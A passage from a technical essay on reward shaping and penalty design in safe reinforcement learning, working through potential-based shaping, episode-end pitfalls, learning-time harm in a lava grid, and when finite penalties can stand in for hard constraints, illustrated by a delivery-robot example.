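The argument against shaping applies only when the reward conflicts with the safety requirement, and in some tasks it doesn't. If the corridor earned 5 instead of 10, the harmless detour would be optimal, and potential-based shaping would keep it optimal whatever the potential. A designer who has established that the task's best policy is harmless can therefore add potential-based rewards without checking again, whereas an arbitrary bonus might make a dangerous policy the best one.

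However, the detour is optimal here only because 6 is more than 5. If customers start paying more for fast delivery and the corridor's reward goes up to 10, the corridor becomes the best route, with or without the shaping. A budget of 0.04 would still stop the robot from taking it every time.

If both routes earn 6, a safety requirement could exclude the corridor without reducing the reward. A potential does not break this tie, because it shifts both returns equally, but it may still affect which route a particular robot settles on. With a potential of −50 in the corridor, a single visit can lower the robot's estimate of that route so far that it keeps to the detour afterwards. But if the robot explores enough to correct its estimates, it will find that the routes are equally good and have no reason to avoid the corridor.

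A permanent bonus of 0.5 for the detour does break the tie. Every policy that is optimal with the bonus was also optimal without it, so the robot loses nothing on the original task. But taking the corridor was optimal without the bonus and no longer is, so the bonus is not policy-invariant in the sense of the 1999 theorem, which requires the two sets of optimal policies to be identical.

A weaker definition of policy invariance would only require that a change add no new optimal policies. Shaping could then exclude an unsafe optimal policy, but only if some safe policy earned exactly as much. In the original delivery example, the detour earns 4 points less than the corridor, so the weaker definition would not help.

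### More freedom in a known environment

A designer who knows the environment can also use bonuses that are not potential-based without changing the optimal policy, and might hope that some of them could enforce safety.

Knowing part of how the environment behaves doesn't necessarily give a designer more options for shaping the reward. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows which transitions are impossible but not the probabilities of the others. They show that potential-based shaping is still the only additive change certain to preserve the optimum, provided that whenever a state has two possible successors, it is possible for separate actions to lead to each.

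For a designer who knows all the probabilities, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the complete set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. A new reward R′ belongs to the set if there is a function W, with a number for each state, such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γW(s′)] ≤ W(s)

for every state and action, and the two sides are equal exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. W is the value function of the new task. The condition means that the old optimal actions achieve the highest value in the new task and all other actions fall short of it.

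This wider condition allows many more changes than a potential does, because a potential always keeps the corridor 4 points ahead of the detour. The designer could cut the corridor's reward from 10 to 6.01 or raise it to 1,000, but could not cut it to 6 or less, because the corridor would then no longer be the only best route.

One family of changes in this wider set, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, could easily mislead someone reading the reward function. It moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. For the delivery robot, a designer could set the reward for a corridor trip at −80 if it injures someone and 20 if it doesn't. The average is still 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−80) = 10. The robot would therefore enter the corridor every time, even though anyone who saw the −80 would probably take it for a strong deterrent.

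If an unsafe policy is optimal, no reward change in the wider set can make it suboptimal, because every change in the set keeps optimal actions optimal. The original argument relied on policy invariance, not on the potential form, so it also applies to these changes.

The wider set is also less suitable for a constrained MDP. It includes the bonus of 2 for the third delivery route, which kept the overall optimal policy the same but changed the best policy within the budget. Skalse and colleagues also identify the changes that preserve every preference between probability distributions over whole runs. These are shaping with a potential that has the same value at every start state, multiplying the reward by a positive constant, and changing the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. They keep all policies in the same order, so a designer can apply them to the reward without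 changing which policy is best within a cost budget.

### What "safe" means in papers on shaping

Researchers often call a shaping method safe because it preserves the objective. Bahrpeyma, for example, writes that established theory guarantees the safety of fixed shaping signals, meaning that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies. The same review later distinguishes objective safety (whether shaping preserves the intended optimum), optimisation stability (whether learning stays stable while the reward changes) and distributional robustness (whether the information behind the shaping remains accurate in the situations the agent reaches as its policy changes). According to Bahrpeyma, potential-based shaping secures only objective safety.

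A method can have objective safety and still cause harm. The delivery robot whose penalty is later cancelled out has full objective safety, yet it injures someone in one out of ten deliveries.

Objective safety also requires a known objective. Bahrpeyma contrasts potential-based shaping with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program learns a reward from people's comparisons of outputs. This method has no separate task reward to preserve, so "safety" means that the learned reward still matches what people want when the agent behaves in ways the comparisons did not cover.

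Berducci and Grosu use the word differently, for a property of the learning algorithm. Before their program adopts a new policy, it estimates the policy's expected costs from recorded runs of the old one. It adopts the new policy only if each expected cost is below a threshold at a chosen confidence level. In one experiment, they set the learning rate to ten times a favourable value. Costs swung wildly from one update to the next without the check, and learning was much steadier with it.

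This kind of safety does concern harm, but the threshold may be just the old policy's estimated harm. An update that reduced the delivery robot's injuries from 0.1 to 0.09 per delivery could count as safe even though the designer's limit was 0.04.

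## How shaping still changes what a trained agent does

The invariance theorem describes optimal policies, and it assumes that any reward the potential takes away is eventually returned. In practice, a mistake in how the program handles the end of an episode can make a temporary penalty permanent. Training also often stops before the agent has found the optimal policy, and while the agent is learning, shaping affects which actions it tries and how much harm it does.

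### Potentials at the end of an episode

The delivery robot stayed out of the corridor because X, the ending with an injury, had a potential of −50, and the robot never got those 50 points back. A potential at an ending can also make an agent worse at its task. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an agent that must choose between two endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

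The cause is the end term in the shaping sum, γ^N Φ(s_N), where s_N is the state in which the episode ends after N steps. The agent's actions determine that state and therefore the size of the term. Grześ suggested in his 2010 doctoral thesis giving no shaping reward on the last step, but he later pointed out that this only moves the problem one step back. Suppose the delivery robot's corridor has a potential of −50 and every other state has 0. Without shaping on the last step, the robot loses 50 when it enters the corridor and never gets it back, so the trip's total reward is −40. The potential of the last state has to be zero, and the last step must still include its shaping reward.

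Grześ shows that giving all endings the same non-zero value is also harmless if there is no discounting. With discounting, a shared value C leaves a term γ^N C, which depends on the episode's length N. The agent then gains by finishing early if C is positive and by delaying if C is negative.

With several agents, a potential at an end state can create a new equilibrium. Grześ describes a game in which two agents can earn 10 by coordinating well, lose 10 by coordinating badly, or settle for 9. Without shaping, a plan that leads to the loss is not an equilibrium, because the first agent can do better by switching to the 9. A large enough potential on the losing end state makes that plan an equilibrium.

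Designers who write the potential by hand can set it to zero wherever an episode ends. Bahrpeyma warns that a potential learned from data will not necessarily be zero there, so the designer has to impose the condition separately.

Some researchers deliberately break the condition that potentials be zero at terminal states. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps them non-zero because shaping that leaves every return effectively unchanged gives the agent no lasting push towards the goal. This method risks changing the optimal policy to speed up learning.

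### Time limits

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. Suppose the delivery robot can wait, episodes last at most 20 steps, and the designer has given the detour a potential of 50 to make it attractive. The robot collects 50 points when it enters the detour and keeps them if it stays there until the episode ends. A trip through the corridor earns only 10, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to wait in the detour and deliver nothing.

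Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. An agent that waits in the detour then loses 50 on the last step, for a total of 0, so the corridor is again the best route. The detour can keep its potential of 50 in episodes where the agent only passes through it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) interprets this as a time-dependent potential that has its usual value until the last step of the episode, whenever that comes, and is then zero.

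In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) set the potential to zero when the task ends but leave it unchanged when the time limit cuts an episode off. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the shaping term left after discounting is at most 0.04 times the largest potential, so it can change the ranking of policies only slightly.

Whether to keep the last state's potential or set it to zero at a time limit depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms treat the time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned afterwards. In the shaped task, a correct estimate is lower by the last state's potential. This exactly cancels the potential left over when the shaping rewards are summed, so the potential should be kept. Other algorithms treat the time limit as the end of the task and add no estimate, so the potential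 should be set to zero.

### Two different discount factors

The cancellation also requires the discount factor in the shaping term to match the one in training. Let the shaping reward be βΦ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent discounts its rewards by γ. A state that the agent reaches at step t and then leaves contributes γ^(t−1)βΦ(s_t) on arrival and −γ^t Φ(s_t) on departure, so what remains is

γ^(t−1)(β − γ)Φ(s_t).

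This is zero for every potential only if β = γ. Otherwise, each state the agent passes through adds a small reward or penalty proportional to its potential.

A common version of this mistake is to use the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with β = 1, in a discounted task. Grześ observes that such a term preserves the optimal policy only if the designer fits it to the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot trains with γ = 0.9 and the corridor has a potential of −50. The corridor is then worth −50 + 0.9 × 60 = 4, and the detour is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the robot takes the detour.

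Swapping the two factors reverses the effect. With β = 0.9 and no discounting in training, the robot loses 45 points when it enters the corridor and gains 50 when it leaves. The corridor is now worth 15 points, so a potential that the designer meant as a deterrent rewards the robot for using the corridor. If the robot could wait there, it would earn another 5 points per step.

### A robot that is safe only halfway through training

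Even when all these conditions hold, shaping affects how an agent behaves while it learns. Suppose the delivery robot uses Q-learning without discounting, and the corridor again has a potential of −50. All its estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its new target. The robot takes the route with the higher estimate 95% of the time and otherwise picks a route at random. While it prefers the detour, it enters the corridor in 2.5% of deliveries.

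After one corridor trip, the robot's estimate for that route falls to −5. The estimate recovers slowly because the robot must first learn that leaving the corridor brings a refund, and only then can it update the choice at the start. By calculation, the corridor's estimate overtakes the detour's on the 41st corridor trip. Since the robot takes the corridor on 2.5% of deliveries, this takes about 1,640 deliveries on average.

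Until then, the robot injures someone in about one delivery in 400, well within a budget of 0.04. Afterwards, it takes the corridor 97.5% of the time and injures someone in about one delivery in ten. The trained robot will almost certainly be one that usually takes the harmless route if training stops after 1,000 deliveries, or the dangerous one if it stops after 3,000.

The delay can depend on details unrelated to safety. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* studies the effect of adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This keeps the ranking of those states the same, but changes whether the shaped rewards are above or below the learner's starting estimates, and therefore which actions the learner repeats.

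The main experiment used a 25-by-25 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a limit of 250 steps per episode. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, an agent found the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps only if the constant matched its starting estimates. With every other constant tested, its performance did not improve, even though the potential was a perfect guide to the goal.

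When every step had a reward of −1 instead, the right constant was a large negative one. For starting estimates of 0 and a discount factor of 0.95, it lowered the potentials by 20. To protect the optimal policy, the potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including at the time limit, so lowering the other potentials created a large bonus for stopping anywhere. This bonus helped keep some agents returning to the place where an earlier episode had happened to run out of time. Runs with the right constant either succeeded very quickly or didn't succeed at all within the training budget.

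The constant also affected how well agents with neural networks learned. In Cart Pole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, agents learned faster and more reliably with some constants than without shaping, but with others their performance stayed close to zero. The choice of constant therefore affected how often the pole fell during training, which would matter for safety if a falling pole could hurt someone.

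### More deaths with a correct potential

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured harm during training more directly. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single opening in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward, and reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with a deduction for each step. The agent saw only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five section of the grid. It learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy through small updates, and each run lasted three million steps. The researchers fixed the conditions and main statistical tests in advance and trained ten agents in each condition.

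The experiment compared two potentials, both equal to −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest path around the lava. The experiment also included a "naive" bonus, which rewarded reducing the straight-line distance to the goal but had no matching penalty for moving away.

| Extra reward | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view | Final success, 7×7 view | Final success, 5×5 view |
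|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% | 76% | 71% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% | 61% | 71% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% | 93% | 89% |
| Naive bonus | 7.7% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

Early deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps. With either view, the straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths and did not reliably speed up learning. The shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views, though the evidence was borderline for the larger one (p = 0.0499), and it also came with more early deaths. The researchers had not planned a formal test of the death rates and call the comparison exploratory, but they had predicted the increase from the mathematics.

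The reason is that both potentials are zero at terminal states, including lava, and negative everywhere else. An agent that steps into lava therefore immediately receives a positive shaping reward as large as the negative potential of the state it left. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 points for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over the whole episode, lava has no advantage, because the shaping rewards for reaching the goal have the same discounted total and the goal also earns the task reward, but an agent that has never reached the goal has not learned this.

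Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried to warn the agent by lowering the potential of the cells next to the lava by 0.118. This made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in death. As with the refunded charge in the delivery example, an agent that steps from one of these cells into the lava gets the 0.118 back on that step, so the warning increases the immediate reward for dying. The warning also lowers the potential of the opening, which is in the same line as the lava and is the only way across.

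Agents trained with the naive bonus had the lowest death rate, but none of them learned the task. They moved in loops, collecting the bonus repeatedly, which is mainly why they stayed out of the lava. A designer who looked only at deaths would have chosen this reward.

Without shaping, deaths were common only early in training. They ended 61% of episodes in the first 50,000 steps, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. Early deaths may not matter in a simulator, but they could be the most important result in the table for a robot that learns among people.

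Shaping can also stop an agent from learning an otherwise easy task. With a wall in place of the lava, all ten unshaped agents with the smaller view learned to cross, but three of the ten trained with the shortest-path potential never did. The failed agents wandered until time ran out. With γ = 0.99 and a negative potential, an agent that stands still gets a small positive reward at every step. Discounting cancels these rewards over the whole episode, but their undiscounted sum keeps growing. In the failed runs, the undiscounted total was 2.51 to 2.77 for a timeout, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal.

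That apparent explanation failed a further test. The researchers raised the potential by 1 everywhere except at terminal states, so that standing still carried a small penalty. Two out of ten agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown.

### Shaping the cost signal

In these experiments, shaping was part of the reward. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) added it to the cost instead. Its safety rules can depend on earlier events, such as a requirement to reach one place within ten steps of entering another. The program tracks progress on such a rule with an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur and enters a special state if the agent breaks the rule. The rule in the shaping comparison needed an automaton with 22 states.

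They tested two ways of assigning potentials to these states. "Automated" shaping gives higher values to states closer to a violation, so moving towards one adds to the cost. "Cycle-based" shaping uses the number of steps the automaton needs to return to its initial state, which encourages the agent to return it there quickly.

Each method was added to two learners, RECREG and QL-λ, on the same 15-by-15 grid. RECREG learns one policy for the task and another for safety, and switches to the safety policy when an action's estimated risk is too high. QL-λ is ordinary Q-learning with a fixed penalty weight on the cost.

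| Learner | Automated shaping | Cycle-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG | Slightly unstable; settled on a worse policy | More stable; reached the best policy |
| QL-λ | Collapsed to the safest policy, with no reward | Improved both safety and reward |

Goodall and Belardinelli report these results as learning curves and descriptions, without summary figures, and for only one environment. They see the collapse as a sign that penalty weights are hard to tune, since a small change in the cost can upset the balance between safety and reward. RECREG was less sensitive, probably because it learns the task and safety separately.

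The success of cycle-based shaping is not clear evidence for potential-based shaping. The automaton cannot return to its initial state after a violation, so the method gives violation states an infinite potential. Taken literally, this definition adds an infinite penalty for breaking the rule and never cancels it, so the invariance theorem does not apply. The improvement may therefore have come partly from the penalty, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of encouraging the agent to return to the initial state.

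### What a designer can claim

A designer's claim that a potential reduced violations has to be limited to the learner, environment and amount of training tested. In the lava experiment, for example, shrinking the agent's view from seven-by-seven cells to five-by-five raised early deaths from 28.9% to 43.0% with the same shortest-path potential, while deaths without shaping fell slightly.

Such a result does not set an upper limit on harm, because more training can undo it. The designer of the delivery robot could not predict from its first 1,000 deliveries that it would switch to the corridor.

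The designer could make a stronger claim by stopping the learning and testing the resulting policy. If the robot's policy no longer changes and the test conditions match those in use, 74 deliveries in a row without an injury let the designer say with 95% confidence that the robot injures someone in fewer than 4% of deliveries. Shaping may have helped produce that policy, but the test provides the evidence for the 4% limit. If the robot starts learning again, the designer needs a new test.

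## Penalties in place of prohibitions

Unlike a potential, which gives back whatever it takes away, a penalty can keep the delivery robot out of the corridor. If the robot loses P points for each injury, a corridor trip is worth 10 − 0.1P on average, while the detour is worth 6. With a penalty of 20, the corridor trip is worth 8 and the robot keeps making it. With a penalty of 41, the trip is worth 5.9, and the only optimal policy is to take the detour every time. Any penalty above 40 produces the behaviour that a ban on injuries would require, although the designer has changed only the reward.

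The example is easy because the robot makes one decision and the danger comes right after it. In most tasks an agent makes many decisions, and the one that leads to an accident may come long before it.

### States with no way back

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates the problem with two cars approaching a pedestrian. One can still brake in time, but the other is going too fast to avoid a collision even with full braking. A ban on collisions therefore has to keep the car out of the second situation too, even though the car has not yet hit anyone.

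A state is viable if some choice of actions from it lets the agent avoid failure forever. Of the two cars, only the first is in a viable state. An agent that never fails must always stay in viable states.

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues ask when a penalty for failure is enough to keep an agent in viable states, those from which it can avoid failure forever. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, that the designer has specified a set of failure states, and that the agent starts in a viable state. They also assume that an agent that leaves the viable states fails within some fixed time T, whatever it does next. Under these assumptions, they prove that if the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure forever and earns as much as any policy that avoids failure can.

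The proof compares how the penalty affects safe and unsafe policies. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return does not depend on the penalty's size. A policy that leaves the viable states must incur it within time T and can collect only limited reward before then. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the value of every non-viable state without limit. Once the penalty is large enough, even the best non-viable state has a lower value than the worst viable one, so an optimal agent stays in the viable states. Raising the penalty further widens this gap but does not change which policies are optimal.

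The best argument for using a penalty as a ban is that the designer has to list the failures but does not have to know which states are viable, because the agent learns that through its value estimates.

The assumption about time T always holds for a deterministic system with finitely many states. It often does not hold in smooth continuous-time models, where an agent just past the point of no return can take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are often unrealistic in this respect.

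### How large the penalty must be

Thomas and colleagues give a simple formula for a slightly different arrangement, in which the agent stays in the failure state for ever and loses C points at every step. (C here is a penalty, not the corridor.) Let rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and suppose an agent in an irrecoverable state reaches a violation within H steps. Then it is enough that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

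To derive this, take the best case for an unsafe action and the worst case for a safe one. The unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on, which is worth

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).

The safe action lets the agent stay safe forever and earn at least r_min at every step, for a discounted return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The formula gives the condition under which this second amount exceeds the first.

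The table gives the result for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Losing C at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure, which is shown in the last column.

| Steps to the violation, H | Penalty per step, C | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The penalty C must grow with H, the maximum number of steps between a fatal choice and the violation, because future penalties are discounted. A penalty 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size when the agent makes the choice. Underestimating H can therefore lead the agent to choose an unsafe course. If the designer sets C at 0.11 because violations seem to follow within 10 steps, but one takes 100, the unsafe course can be worth up to 59 points. The agent would prefer it to a safe course that earned 0.5 at every step,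 which is worth 50.

The penalty needed also depends on the ordinary rewards. Massiani and colleagues computed thresholds for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 point for being at the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When the satellite instead earned the point for being at roughly the right height, whatever its speed, the necessary penalty rose to 111, because failure was already unavoidable from some of the rewarded states. A third reward, which subtracted points for moving fast and for using the thruster, needed a penalty of 136. Staying in some safe states lost so many points that, without a large enough penalty, failing gave a higher total reward.

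Thomas and colleagues built their formula into a program that learns a model of its surroundings, looks 10 steps ahead, and recalculates C from the rewards it has seen. On four simulated walking and running robots, where a violation was usually a fall, it earned returns comparable to those of several other safe learning methods, with far fewer violations. Their safety proof requires the agent to plan for the worst outcome possible under its model. In the experiments they used the average outcome instead, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore, so the proof does not cover the program they tested.

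### When an unsafe policy usually gets away with it

In a deterministic environment, a policy that causes a violation is penalized every time it runs, but in the delivery robot's corridor, nine trips out of ten bring no penalty. A penalty can still work as a ban there, provided that the environment has finitely many states and actions and that some policy never causes a violation.

With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest expected number of violations among the unsafe ones. Call this number v, which is positive, and let g be the most by which any policy's reward, before penalties, can exceed that of the best safe policy. With a penalty P for each violation, an unsafe deterministic policy gains at most g and loses at least Pv, so it does worse than the best safe policy if P is larger than g/v. Randomising does not help, because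 a randomised policy is optimal only if every action it might take is optimal. If an optimal randomised policy could cause a violation, some unsafe deterministic policy would also have to be optimal, which is impossible when P is larger than g/v.

For the delivery robot, g is 4 and v is 0.1, which gives the threshold of 40 again.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a result of this kind and uses it to train controllers with ordinary unconstrained algorithms. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) restates the result for finite MDPs and shows that it covers rules like "never enter these states" but not "enter this state eventually". Suppose a robot earns a point for every step it waits and nothing once it has reached its charging station, which it must eventually do. Waiting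 one step longer always earns more, so there is no best policy among those that obey the rule, and no reward can single one out. The paper shows that a program can still come as close to the best possible return as the designer likes.

### Letting the agent find the penalty

The threshold g/v depends on quantities that a designer rarely knows. In *ROSARL* ("reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) propose that the agent work out the penalty itself. They argue that a separate cost is no easier to design than a good reward, and that it also requires a limit and a special algorithm. They appeal to the reward hypothesis and conclude that it is better to fix the reward.

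Their setting is a task without discounting that ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. A policy counts as safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible, so the definition also applies where some risk is unavoidable. On entering an unsafe state, the agent receives the "Minmax penalty" in place of its usual reward. Unless the lowest ordinary reward is lower still, this equals

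(R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability.

The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of the task, from any state and under any policy that is sure to finish. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and controllability is the smallest of these differences.

In the paper's small example, the agent loses a point per step, the safe goal is two steps away, and the unsafe ending is one step away. When actions are deterministic, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the formula gives −2, which is exactly the threshold.

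For the delivery robot, the diameter is 2, the controllability is 0.1 and rewards run from 0 to 10, so the formula gives −200. This is sufficient, but so is −31, which reduces what the corridor earns to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 31 = 5.9, below what the detour earns. The paper also claims that any reward for unsafe states milder than the formula's makes the optimal policy unsafe. The delivery example contradicts this, because with −100 the corridor earns −1 and the robot still takes the detour.

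If there were a second harmless detour, two policies would be equally safe, so the controllability would be 0 and the formula would be undefined, even though a penalty of 41 would still work. The finite-environment argument avoids this problem because it compares the best safe policy only with unsafe ones.

In practice, the agent computes neither quantity. It tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty, which amounts to assuming that the controllability is 1. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, use the same rule and stress that it adds no settings to tune. The penalty can be too small when violations happen by chance. If the delivery robot's estimates stay between 0 and 10, the reward for an injury will be −10, the corridor will earn 8 on average, and the robot will keep using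 it. According to the 2023 paper, the penalty should grow as accidents lower the agent's estimates, but accidents are unlikely to lower them much if the corridor still earns 8 on average.

The experiments were more encouraging. The first used a grid with a patch of lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step. Over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed penalties of up to 5 points with the learned penalty. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

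The main test was a simulated robot driving to a goal among obstacles, with ten runs per method. A collision ended the episode. The test compared TRPO with the learned penalty to TRPO alone and to two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of 0. The last three achieved high returns but collided relatively often. TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less often, with somewhat lower returns. A limit of 0 forbids collisions, so the constrained algorithms failed to satisfy their constraint. This is evidence that a penalty can be easier to train with than a constraint, at least in this task.

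The paper acknowledges that its method handles only violations that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad, whether the robot breaks a vase or hits a baby.

### Violations too rare for the penalty

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for controlling AI agents while they run, argues that a finite penalty cannot in general replace a hard constraint. His counterexample has two actions. The safe one earns 0. The risky one earns g with probability 1 − ε and causes a violation, with a penalty of M, with probability ε. The risky action is better on average whenever

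ε < g/(g + M).

Some values of ε satisfy this however large M is. With g = 10 and a penalty of M = 1,000,000, an agent that maximises reward will accept a violation rate of up to about one in 100,000.

The calculation is correct, but it lets the environment change after the designer has chosen the penalty. If ε is fixed first, any M above g(1 − ε)/ε makes the risky action worse than the safe one. In the delivery example, the threshold is 4/ε, which is 40 when ε is 0.1 and 4,000 when ε is 0.001. The example therefore shows that no single penalty works for every environment. Besanson says that it does not rule out every reward function. It also does not establish his more general proposition, that in some settings no finite penalty is enough, because each setting in the example has a sufficient one.

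The proposition is true if the agent has a continuous range of actions. Suppose the delivery robot can drive through the corridor at any speed x between 0 and 1. The trip earns 6 + 4x and injures someone with probability 0.1x². With a penalty of P per injury, where P is at least 20, the best speed is 20/P, which is never zero, so the robot always takes some risk. At P = 1,000, it drives at a speed of 0.02 and injures someone in one delivery out of 25,000. A ban would require a speed of 0. The finite-environment argument fails here because the violation rates of the unsafe policies have no smallest value, and the risk falls faster than the extra reward as x approaches 0.

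If the designer doesn't know ε but is sure it is at least 0.001, a penalty above 4,000 is enough. Without such a lower bound, no penalty is certain to be enough. A budget of zero injuries states the requirement correctly whatever ε is, which is an advantage of Besanson's preferred formulation, but it doesn't help the robot discover the danger. With ε = 0.001, the robot has about a 90% chance of making a hundred corridor trips without an injury, in which case it will estimate both the corridor's cost and the penalty as 0.

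A designer who already knows that the corridor is dangerous can avoid the problem by penalising the robot for entering it, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A penalty of 5 is then enough for every ε. For long chains of events, Massiani and colleagues similarly advise penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure.

Choosing a very large penalty as a precaution can rule out every useful policy if none is perfectly safe. Suppose the detour also injures someone once in a million deliveries, and the robot can refuse to deliver and earn 0. With a penalty of 10 million per injury, the detour is worth 6 − 10 = −4, so the robot refuses every job. A strict ban would have the same effect, so the problem is the requirement of perfect safety. If the robot couldn't refuse, no policy would be safe, and the return of every policy would fall without limit as the penalty grew. *The Weakest Link* (2026)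 suggests using this pattern to test whether a constraint is impossible to meet.

### What large penalties do to training

The theorems concern optimal policies, but the size of a penalty also affects whether training finds one. A large penalty for a rare event is a noisy signal. One version of the delivery task might have an injury rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 50, and another a rate of 0.001 and a penalty of 5,000. In both, injuries lower the corridor's average by 5 points. To estimate that average with a standard error of 1 point, the robot needs 225 corridor trips in the first version and about 25,000 in the second.

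*CSPO* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks. They learn by following estimated gradients, and large penalty coefficients increase the variance of those gradients and can make the agent overcautious. The paper adds that the shape of the penalty matters. Smooth penalties, such as the square of the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit, generally become exact only as the coefficient goes to infinity, because they are almost flat near the limit. For example, if the penalty is 1,000 times the square of the delivery robot's expected injuries, the robot's best policy is to take the corridor in 20% of deliveries.

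Large penalties also discourage exploration. An agent that loses 1,000 points whenever it makes a mistake may learn to do very little. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used agents with penalties of 1 and 1,000 as baselines. For a flying robot, it started these agents from a policy that could already fly, to avoid poor early exploration. *FAITH* (2026) describes the underlying conflict: when safety and the task require opposite changes to the policy, an update that improves one can undo progress on the other.

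The best penalty size varies from task to task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) penalised agents for actions that a safeguard had to correct. In two tasks every penalty tested gave stable learning, but a simulated quadrotor needed one of the higher penalties. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the agent and its goal, a low penalty worked best. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although in theory a larger one does no harm. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety once a neural network approximates the values, because lowering the value of an unsafe state can then lower the values of safe states too.

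A further difficulty arises with many popular algorithms, which add a bonus for entropy (randomness in the agent's choices) to help the agent explore. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. The optimal policy for the combined objective gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty then reproduces the constrained solution exactly. A large enough penalty can still bring the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen positive level.

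For the delivery robot, the probability of taking the corridor becomes

1 / (1 + e^((0.1P − 4)/α)),

where α is the temperature. At α = 1, a penalty of 50 still leaves the robot in the corridor 27% of the time, although 50 is well above the old threshold of 40. To get below one trip in a thousand, the designer needs a penalty of about 110. At α = 10 the figure is about 730. Massiani and colleagues likewise found in a grid world that a higher temperature eventually overcomes any fixed penalty.

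A designer can recover exact safety by removing the randomness after training. The paper proves that if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy that always takes the most probable action is safe. In its experiments, such policies also handled disturbances better when they had been trained at a higher temperature, because the entropy bonus had trained them to avoid states with few safe actions. This caution also made a simulated one-legged robot move more slowly at higher temperatures, and in some runs the robot learned to stand still.

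### Finding the smallest sufficient change

Since oversized penalties cause trouble, a designer might want the smallest change to the reward that makes the agent safe. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues studied this problem in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), for a finite environment that the designer knows completely. The designer marks some actions as inadmissible in certain states. Under the new reward, every deterministic policy within a fixed margin of the optimum must avoid these actions in every state it visits. They measure the size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual rewards.

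The smallest change that works may include increases in reward as well as penalties. In the delivery example, subtracting slightly more than 4 points at the corridor's entrance makes the detour optimal, with a change of size about 4. The designer could instead subtract just over 1 point from each of the two steps through the corridor and add the same amount to each step of the detour. This also makes the detour optimal, with a change of size about 2.

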